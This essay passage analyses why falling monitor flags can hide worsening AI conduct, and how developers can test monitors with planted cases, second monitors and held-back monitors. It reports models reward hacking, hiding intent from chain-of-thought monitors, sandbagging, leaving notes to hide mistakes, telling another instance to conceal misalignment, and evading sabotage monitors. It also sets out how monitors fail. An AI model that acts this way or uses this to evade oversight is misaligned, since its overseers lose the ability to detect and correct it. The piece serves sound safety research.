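| After, if only detection changed | 10% | 10% | 100 | 900 |

The same 100 flags could mean that the monitor missed 25 cases or 900. False alarms make the reading harder still to interpret.

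When the number of alarms fell in October, the head of safety could look for something a colleague had changed, such as a filter or the model's permissions. This time the model itself has changed. Nobody has touched the monitor or its rules, so a log of changes to the monitor would be empty.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, described a similar problem in 1975. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. For example, a central bank might set a target for one measure of the money supply because it has moved with spending in the past. Commercial banks can then shift business into forms that the measure leaves out, which weakens the relationship between the measure and spending.

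A year later the American economist Robert Lucas criticised his colleagues for forecasting the effects of new policies from estimates of how people had behaved under old ones. People form expectations about policy, so their behaviour may change when the policy does, and the old estimates may no longer hold.

Goodhart's law suggests that flags will become less informative if a developer trains a model to avoid them or rewards managers for having few. The Lucas critique casts doubt on the 80 per cent detection rate, because the developer measured it on a model that had never been penalised for a flag. Training with that penalty produces a different model, and the old rate may not apply to it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) identifies the same weakness in tests. A test is useful only if a system's behaviour during it is informative about its behaviour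 in use, but a system that pursues its objectives competently may adapt to the test.

How quickly a monitor fails depends on what is learning and from what signal. Neither Goodhart nor Lucas gives a way to calculate this for a particular monitor, and some measures stay informative under considerable pressure. Four routes to failure matter most for AI developers.

| Route | What learns | Signal | Speed |
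|---|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards the absence of flags | The model, through RL | Points it loses when a monitor flags its work | Within one training run |
| Evaluation awareness | The model, which comes to recognise tests | Differences between tests and ordinary work | The ability can grow within a training run; the model can then use it within a single task |
| Inheritance | A later model, or another copy of the same one | Data or instructions that an earlier model produced | Minutes for an instruction, months for a new generation |
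| Launch incentives | Staff and managers | Which results win approval | Usually over several launches |

### Training that rewards the absence of flags

Suppose the coding model earns one point if a program passes its tests, but nothing if the monitor flags the attempt. Honest work succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. Cheating always passes the tests, so it earns 1 − *d* on average, where *d* is the detection rate for that way of cheating. If the monitor detects 80 per cent of these attempts, cheating earns 0.2 points on average, and training favours honest work.

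The model's attempts vary, however. If it happens to find a way of cheating that the monitor detects only 10 per cent of the time, that method earns 0.9 points on average, and training will strengthen it. This can happen without the model planning or wanting to deceive anyone.

If honest work succeeds with probability *p*, cheating has the higher expected reward whenever the detection rate *d* is below 1 − *p*. When honest work succeeds 95 per cent of the time, even a poor monitor removes the incentive to cheat. When it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, the monitor has to detect more than 95 per cent of cases of every kind of cheating the model might try. Developers most want their models to improve on the hardest tasks, where monitors need the highest detection rates.

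In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks whose tests had faults it could exploit, and used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to monitor it. GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of the model's systematic cheats when it could read the chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it saw only the model's actions.

The researchers then penalised the model when the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With light pressure, the model became more honest and more capable. With heavier pressure, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer showed an intention to cheat, and the monitor missed most of the cheating. In a comparison run without the penalty, the model also cheated, but its chain of thought usually showed this.

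Baker and colleagues counted the cheats separately from the flags, so they could tell whether the model was cheating less or the monitor was catching less of it. A developer can't make that separate count for kinds of cheating it doesn't know about. The experiment used one company's model on one kind of task, and it doesn't establish how much pressure is safe. But it shows that a model can learn to hide misconduct within a single training run, and that the penalty may produce good results at first.

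OpenAI's guidelines would remove the most direct pressure by keeping the chain of thought from graders, but some indirect pressure can remain. If a researcher tries twenty training recipes and keeps the one that produces the fewest flags, she may be choosing the most honest model or the one whose misbehaviour her monitor is worst at detecting. This selection takes weeks instead of hours, and she may not think of it as training against the monitor.

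### Evaluation awareness

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being evaluated could appear harmless in tests and behave differently in use. Recognising an evaluation can also distort tests of ability. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to seem less dangerous.

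In September 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

The researchers also found that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one training run. They altered the models' reasoning to test whether this awareness affected covert actions. Such actions became less common when the reasoning mentioned a test and more common when the researchers removed those mentions, so they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

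*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that tests models in chat and in control of simulated robots, gives some idea of the possible effect. On hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning could be read, one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39 per cent of the others.

Suppose suspicion causes that whole difference, and the model never suspects a test in real use. If it suspects a test in a fifth of evaluation episodes, evaluators will measure an unsafe rate of 36 per cent. If a later version does so in four-fifths of them, they will measure 27 per cent. The measured rate falls by a quarter, but the model still acts unsafely 39 per cent of the time in real use.

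Suspicion of a test may not cause the refusals, though. A model may be more likely to suspect a test when a request is blatantly dangerous, and it would refuse those requests anyway. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model guessed that the correct response might be to refuse, then decided that the test probably called for the robot to pour, and poured.

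Other results also disagree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which steering a model's awareness of being evaluated changed its behaviour by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. Another found that adding or removing written suspicion of being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). A good result may therefore overstate how well a model behaves, but evaluators can't apply one standard correction to every model.

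Developers also can't rely on a model to write down its suspicion that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the rate at which models voice this awareness as only a lower bound on how often they have it. It cites Anthropic's finding that when researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing awareness, it sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

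In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), RL strengthened a model's tendency to behave differently depending on whether it was under oversight. This model wrote about being tested in 0 to 1 per cent of episodes, compared with 6 to 23 per cent for the original model and a comparison model. An evaluator who searched the transcripts for suspicion of testing would therefore have been more concerned about the other two models than about this one.

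*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six open-weight models and found that all of them represented tests and real use differently in at least some layers. This doesn't prove that they act on the difference. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that the tests were unreliable.

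### What one model passes to the next

A developer may train a new model partly on an older model's work after removing everything its monitor flagged. In the opening example, the older model misbehaves in 1,000 of 10,000 tasks. If the developer removes the 800 flagged cases, 200 cases of misconduct remain among 9,200 tasks, or 2.2 per cent. The monitor missed all 200, so any misconduct the new model copies from them will probably be hard for the same monitor to detect.

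A model can sometimes pass a trait to another model through training data that contains no visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data with no apparent connection to animals. After training on this data, a second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The researchers passed on misaligned behaviour in a similar way.

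The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, which limits how far it could spread. But developers often build several models from one base, as OpenAI hoped to do after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A filter that looks for misconduct in the training data would find nothing to remove.

Instructions can spread much faster than traits. GPT-5.6 Sol's notes to itself about hiding mistakes affected only its own later work, but METR's June evaluation (2026) also mentions incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR learned of these incidents from OpenAI and does not say whether the other instance complied. If such an instruction worked, the other instance could become harder to monitor within minutes, without any training.

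Later models can also learn about monitoring from what people publish. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites research suggesting that models which learn about evaluations in training may behave more safely when evaluated, even if they never mention being tested. Publishing every detail of a test helps outsiders check it, but may also help the next model recognise it.

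### Staff who learn what gets a launch approved

Suppose the coding model's last launch slipped by three weeks after evaluators ran their most realistic test, and the launch before that went ahead on time after a quicker test. The evaluators may choose the quicker test next time without being ordered to, because they and the manager who sets their deadlines remember which one led to trouble.

Honest measurements can still produce a misleading report. If a model's true misconduct rate is 10 per cent and five engineers each measure it on a different random sample of 100 tasks, the lowest of their five results will be about 6.6 per cent on average. If their manager shows the committee only that result, the committee will typically underestimate the misconduct rate by about a third.

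JPMorgan Chase's trading losses of 2012 show how much can depend on the choice of measure. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in a 2013 report. The bank's Chief Investment Office managed a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank tracked the office's risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst few trading days.

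In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days in a row. Senior executives temporarily raised that limit from $125 million to $140 million, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model that one of its own staff had developed. The new model cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions.

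The lower figure left room under the limit, which the traders used to increase the portfolio's net size from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. JPMorgan's own inquiry found a spreadsheet error in the new model that made markets look calmer than they were. In May the bank went back to the old model, which put the office's average VaR for the first quarter at $129 million instead of $67 million.

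The case does not prove that anyone designed the new model to deceive. Staff had been developing it since 2011 and thought the old one overstated the risk, which is a legitimate reason to replace a measure. But they wanted a lower number, and the bank's inquiry found some evidence that pressure had led the model's reviewers to rush. A model that doubled the reported risk would surely have met more resistance. The bank also had other warnings. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April, but managers found reasons to raise or ignore the limits.

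An AI developer could make the same mistake. Its safety team might replace a monitor that holds up launches with one that raises half as many flags. The new monitor may well be more accurate, but the people who chose it would have welcomed fewer flags even if it were not.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

A measure of ability can also depend on how much misconduct the evaluators detect. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR detected GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies more often than it had detected this in any other public model tested in the same way. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

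| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of METR's tasks |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on other results that OpenAI had shared.

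METR's usual method works only for cheating that evaluators detect. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another 30. It scores 50 per cent if the evaluators catch every cheat, but 70 per cent if they catch only ten. A later version that cheats less visibly would therefore seem both more honest and more capable.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misconduct reassuring. It reasoned that OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power, and partly credited the company's practice of not training against the chain of thought. It warned that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

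The warning is sound, but the reassurance is weaker, because a shopkeeper who catches clumsy thieves learns little about how many skilled ones go uncaught. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks later, raised the problem METR had described. OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, and it received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also less likely to leave itself instructions to hide mistakes, and OpenAI concluded that it was better aligned.

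But Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI found that the model had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. According to the model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, its monitorability was "significantly lower" than GPT-5.6 Sol's for most output lengths.

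If the monitor detects the same share of both models' misconduct, half as many flags for Astra means half as much misconduct. If its detection rate for Astra is three-quarters of its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra misbehaves about two-thirds as often. If it is half the rate for Sol, the two models misbehave equally often, and if it is lower still, Astra misbehaves more often. OpenAI's reading therefore depends on how much the detection rate fell on these tasks.

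OpenAI replies that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that its other alignment tests also found fewer violations. It has seen no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text. These are good reasons to think at least some of the improvement is real, but they give weaker support for its full size because evaluation awareness may have affected the results of some of those alignment tests.

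OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now states some of these limits. In a revision six days after the release, the company added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also distinguished metagaming, in which the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, from oversight gaming, in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. The distinction is useful because a model that only reasons about its grader has done no harm. But OpenAI measures only the metagaming that the model writes down, so a model that reveals less in its chain of thought will also seem to do less metagaming.

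Astra may have become harder to read because of its design rather than because it learned from monitors. It reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and let the model do more of its work without writing it down. Some experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other developers copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. A developer that sees detection rates fall has to consider the model's design as well as its training.

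### When fewer flags do mean better conduct

Learning from a monitor can also improve conduct. A trainee surgeon who seems to make fewer mistakes after a supervisor's criticism has usually learned to operate better rather than to hide her mistakes. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI credits chain-of-thought monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. Baker and colleagues also saw real improvement while the pressure on their model was light.

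If evaluators treat many flags as evidence that a model is dangerous and few flags as evidence that it has learned to hide dangerous behaviour, no result could count as evidence that the model is safe, and a developer would gain nothing by improving it. Few flags therefore need to count as evidence of safety under some conditions that a developer could meet.

A developer can show that misconduct has fallen without knowing the precise detection rate. In the opening example, flags fell from 8 to 1 per cent, so misconduct has fallen if the monitor still detects more than 10 per cent of cases. If the developer can show, perhaps by planting known cases, that the monitor detects at least 40 per cent, then misconduct is at most 2.5 per cent, a quarter of what it was. Only the claim that misconduct fell to 1.25 per cent requires detection to have stayed at 80 per cent.

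A drop in flags is also stronger evidence of less cheating when the developer used earlier flags to remove a cause. If a flag leads an engineer to a faulty test and she repairs it, that way of cheating no longer earns reward, whether or not the monitor would have noticed it. If the developer only deducts points for flagged reasoning, it rewards hidden cheating along with honest work. A developer that wants credit for fewer flags should therefore record how it responded to the earlier ones.

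Evidence that played no part in training deserves more weight than evidence that did. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests of Astra came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so a high refusal rate on those prompts suggests that the model learned something general. In another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read, and the model's success rate in resisting them rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. This result is weaker evidence by itself, because OpenAI tested the model with the same automated approach it had used to train it.

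Comparisons with older models can also mislead. OpenAI points out that its jailbreak prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, which therefore score badly on them. A new model might score better even if it were no safer in general, because the prompts weren't designed to defeat it.

If the coding model really oversteps its permissions less often, results outside the monitor's view should also improve, and engineers should complain about fewer deleted files and unrequested changes. If the monitor's flags fall by seven-eighths while those complaints stay level, the developer should suspect that the monitor is missing violations. Complaints arrive late and miss misconduct that leaves no visible damage, but they don't affect the model's training reward unless someone decides to use them that way.

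Staff need a similar rule. JPMorgan compared the two measures and knew how far the new model would lower the reported risk, but this was not enough to protect it. If it had also halved the limit until someone with no stake in the trades had explained the difference, the switch would not have let the traders take more risk. An AI developer that replaces a monitor could scale its thresholds in the same way, for example by reducing a limit of 30 flags to 15 if the new monitor raises half as many on the same tasks.

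Apollo Research has begun to examine some of these conditions at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the monitors could not have detected attempts, finding none would be weak evidence that none occurred.

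## Testing whether a monitor still works

A developer can test whether its monitor would notice misconduct by staging examples of it. It first writes down what the monitor must catch. It then plants known cases, compares the monitor with another that works differently, and keeps one monitor out of training and launch decisions. It repeats the test after each stage of training, and decides in advance what result would make it stop relying on the monitor.

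### Planting known cases

"Misconduct" is too vague to test. For the coding model, the head of safety might write that the monitor must cover every run that can use tools and, within ten minutes, flag at least 99 in 100 attempts to send company code to an outside address. If she writes this down before the results arrive, as Landau advised, her colleagues can't decide later that a missed case wasn't misconduct.

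Her staff then create the cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Staff might edit a copy of a real log so that it contains an unauthorised transfer, or tell the model to attempt one inside a sealed environment. They mix these cases with ordinary work and don't tell the reviewers which are which. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

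Too many planted cases can distort the result when people do the reviewing. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a target in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If a tenth of the week's flags are plants, reviewers may be more alert and do better than in an ordinary week.

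Suppose the monitor catches all 300 planted cases. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching 300 in a row is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 1 per cent. A monitor that missed more than that would probably have missed at least one. For *n* cases and no misses, the rule is:

95% upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A monitor that catches all 300 test cases could still have a miss rate of 1 per cent, and it would have to catch all 3,000 in a larger test to bring that bound down to 0.1 per cent.

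The bound also applies only to cases like those planted. If the 300 cases cover six kinds of misconduct equally, there are 50 of each, and the bound for any one kind is about 6 per cent. If staff wrote ten scenarios and reworded each one 30 times, the monitor may catch all 30 versions for the same reason. In the worst case, the 300 cases are equivalent to only ten, and the bound is about 26 per cent. The test gives no bound for kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

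OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack has this weakness, because it tests the current monitors on a single known incident. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, but that nobody has published an independent validation.

Reading a random sample of what a monitor did not flag can reveal misconduct that nobody anticipated. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a version of this. OpenAI's monitoring starts with activation probes, small programs that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. The company sends a random 5 per cent of what the probes do not flag to the next layer, where an AI model reviews it. Frontier RL runs and internal coding work skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer.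 The sample can reveal what the probes miss, but only if the reviewer detects it.

Random samples work well for common misconduct. If the coding model's monitor misses 200 cases in a week, a 5 per cent sample of the unflagged tasks will contain about ten of them. But if it misses one serious case in a million tasks, the same sample has a 5 per cent chance of containing it, and staff or software would have to read about 50,000 tasks. Planted cases are more practical for testing whether the monitor catches rare and severe misconduct.

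### Estimating what two monitors missed

A second monitor can help a developer estimate how much real misconduct went unnoticed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they catch some, mark and release them, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose monitor A flags 60 real cases in a month and monitor B flags 50, with 30 in common. Staff have checked them all, so there are no false alarms among them. A found 30 of the 50 cases that B found, or 60 per cent. If A also finds 60 per cent of all cases, its 60 cases imply a total of 100:

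estimated total = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the monitors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 cases, so they missed about 20. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 84 to 116, and the number missed from about 4 to 36.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to catch a case that A caught than one that A missed. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose another 50 cases happened on a machine whose logs neither monitor reads. The true total is now 150 and the monitors missed 70, but the three numbers in the calculation haven't changed, so the estimate is still 100. A milder version of the error occurs when the same cases are easy for both monitors to catch. They then overlap more than independent monitors would, so each seems better than it is and the estimate is too low.

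The estimate can also be too high, because monitors that specialise in different things, such as deception and network traffic, may overlap very little. An overestimate wastes investigators' time, whereas an underestimate may lead the developer to stop looking.

Planted cases can show which error is more likely. Suppose A and B each miss 30 of 300 planted cases. If they fail independently, they will both miss about three of the same cases. If they both miss the same 18, they share a weakness, and the developer should treat its estimate of real misconduct as a minimum.

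The most useful second monitor therefore examines different evidence. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internals, so it has an interest in the result. A probe of this kind doesn't need the model to write anything incriminating, but it may share blind spots with a monitor that reads text if engineers trained it on cases that such a monitor had labelled. A model that edits its logs could mislead every monitor that reads them. This is a reason to keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, as OpenAI has suggested, according to The Indian Express.

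### Keeping a monitor out of training

OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from automated graders, but this protects only one source of evidence, the model's reasoning. Under its guidelines, graders would still penalise models that try to exploit their test environments, so a model may learn to cheat in ways its actions don't reveal.

This protection also means rewarding more cheats. Baker and colleagues measured detection rates of 95 per cent with the chain of thought and 60 per cent without it. At those rates, a grader without access to the reasoning would reward 40 cheats in every 100 instead of 5. The developer accepts the extra rewarded cheats, which strengthen the habit of cheating, so that its monitor can still detect cheating. It can prevent some of them by repairing the faulty tests that make them possible.

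Separation can also fail by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses an OpenAI report that graders had seen chains of thought during some of its recent models' training. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage, and it has kept its policy against showing graders the reasoning. The episode shows that developers should check what their graders receive, because such a policy does not prevent accidental exposure.

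Even if no grader sees the monitor's output, researchers do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks misalignment flags throughout RL and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify the training. Acting on these flags is also a form of selection, though ignoring them would be reckless. Suppose a researcher has five versions of the coding model, each misbehaving in 10 per cent of tasks. The monitor detects 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 per cent of their misconduct respectively, so it flags between 8 and 4 per cent of their tasks. If she keeps the version with the fewest flags, she gets half the flag rate of the most-flagged version but no improvement in conduct.

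A held-back monitor, one that nobody uses to train or choose models, could expose this. The developer would run it on the version the researcher kept and on one she rejected. If both score equally badly, she selected for concealment rather than better conduct. Someone outside research should run the monitor, and the developer should keep the monitor's code and the planted cases away from the model too. That takes some care at a company like OpenAI, where a model used internally may be able to read the company's code and Slack messages.

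A monitor left out of launch decisions can be used to check the working monitor. The risk committee needs to learn only whether the two still agree within a margin fixed in advance. One yes or no per launch gives researchers little information for tuning the model against the held-out monitor, whereas a daily chart of its flags would let them do so, perhaps without noticing.

A held-back monitor also becomes less reliable as a test when developers use it to choose among methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to train small models to behave better, and hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents. The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods. For the final test of the chosen methods, they used Petri, which simulates conversations designed to provoke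 misbehaviour, because they had not used it to choose anything.

The same rule should apply to a monitor that finds something dangerous. If the held-back monitor detects the coding model copying customers' data, staff have to act at once. But if they change the training because of what the monitor found, that monitor is no longer independent of training, and the developer needs a new one.

### Retesting and deciding when to stop

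A detection rate describes one model at one stage of development. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. It has also run its full set of monitorability tests on older models back to o3, which makes a decline in monitorability from one model to the next easier to see. It has published much of the data and code so that other developers can report comparable results.

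A reassuring test result can go out of date within months. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (March 2026) describes a test in which a model must, for example, answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI found this encouraging, since a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it. By September, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its reasoning.

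Each stage may make monitoring easier or harder. In the study behind that test, larger open-weight models had more control over their reasoning, but one common type of RL reduced that control by more than a factor of ten. A developer who retests only before release would see the combined effect of the stages and could not tell what each one contributed.

Test cases also become less useful over time. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It also found that models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A test may therefore rank two models correctly even if its rates are wrong, so staff should add new planted cases but keep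 some old ones for comparison.

The head of safety also has to decide in advance how many misses are too many. If she rejects any monitor that misses even one of 300 planted cases, a good monitor that misses only 0.2 per cent of cases will fail the test 45 per cent of the time, and people will soon make exceptions to a rule that keeps rejecting good monitors. If she plants 1,000 cases and allows up to four misses, the same monitor will pass about 95 per cent of the time. Even with four misses, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is just below 1 per cent.

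Her rules for the coding model might look like this. She would base the limits on the miss rates she will accept, which are 1 per cent for the two dangerous kinds of misconduct and 20 per cent for cheating on tests.

| Misconduct | Planted cases | Misses that end reliance | What the company does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending code or data outside | 1,000 | 5 or more | Cuts off the model's network access |
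| Altering logs | 1,000 | 5 or more | Removes the model's access to any system where it could change a log |
| Rewriting tests so that they pass | 300 | 49 or more | Has people check a random sample of finished work |

A company that stops relying on a monitor no longer treats a lack of flags as evidence that the model behaved well, since the number of flags also falls when detection gets worse. It can keep the monitor running, because a poor monitor still catches some misconduct. If a safety case depends on the monitor, that part of the argument fails, and the company has to supply other evidence or restrict the model.

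Outsiders can test monitors too. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system when they stress-tested it.

### AI models as monitors

OpenAI's monitoring system is mostly AI. After the probes, a model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence. Diario TI reports that for sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. No developer could hire enough people to do this for millions of runs, and people would be too slow to interrupt an attack.

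Models also don't get tired as human reviewers do, so they give the thousandth transcript the same attention as the first. But even if a hundred copies of one model read a transcript, they all have the same blind spots. Shared causes also weaken a company's human checkers, though to a lesser degree.

Choosing a different model helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

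Models also tend to favour work that resembles their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models judge summaries of news articles. Models gave their own summaries higher scores than people thought they deserved, and models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges also favoured other models whose mistakes resembled their own.

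These experiments used exam questions and short texts rather than logs of misconduct, and the models are now old, so they don't establish how many violations a modern model would overlook in the work of a model from its own family. The review of the Hugging Face transcripts, in which AI reviewers often took the agents' point of view, is closer to actual monitoring. A developer can measure the effect by giving the same planted cases of misconduct to a monitor from the model's own family and to one from another developer.

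The same problem affects how companies measure their own progress. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share was below 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. If one model rated both months under the same instructions, its bias would probably distort the monthly figures more than the rise between them. If the rater changed, part of the rise could come from the new rater. A few people could check this by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

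### AI models as safety researchers

The case for letting models do safety research is much the same as for letting them monitor. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are now the bottleneck in alignment, because there are far more promising ideas than people to test them. Their agents outperformed human researchers at the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

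Chen and colleagues extended this to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open-weight model and sharing the results. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed.

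The agents reduced all ten problems. They closed the least of the gap for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), at 26 per cent, and the most for reward hacking, at 96 per cent. The best methods also improved results on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers set a good example by using the operating system, rather than a rule, to keep the agents away from the hidden data. They also required the agents to improve on several benchmarks at once, because training against a single benchmark did not produce results that held elsewhere.

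On the seven problems for which people also proposed methods, the best automated method beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, after about six hours of searching on average. The comparison is uneven because the people had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck alone would raise it. Anthropic therefore presents the result as support for having Claude find promising methods and people refine them.

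The study covers only misbehaviour that someone already knows how to measure. It did not test whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks, which a frontier model would normally go through. It checked for lost ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

Another experiment is closer to how a developer would use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet was optimising its results on Petri, the same test that produced the 65 per cent figure. Petri was therefore no longer a held-back test, and the comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet's method works.

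Dependence is most visible in how the study looked for cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code before it ran and reviewed the transcripts afterwards. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the 39 cases produced a method that the study reported.

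That count depends on the reviewer's detection rate. There were about 49 cases if Opus 4.8 caught 80 per cent of the cheating by its own copies, and about 98 if it caught 40 per cent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that Opus 4.8 caught most of them, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

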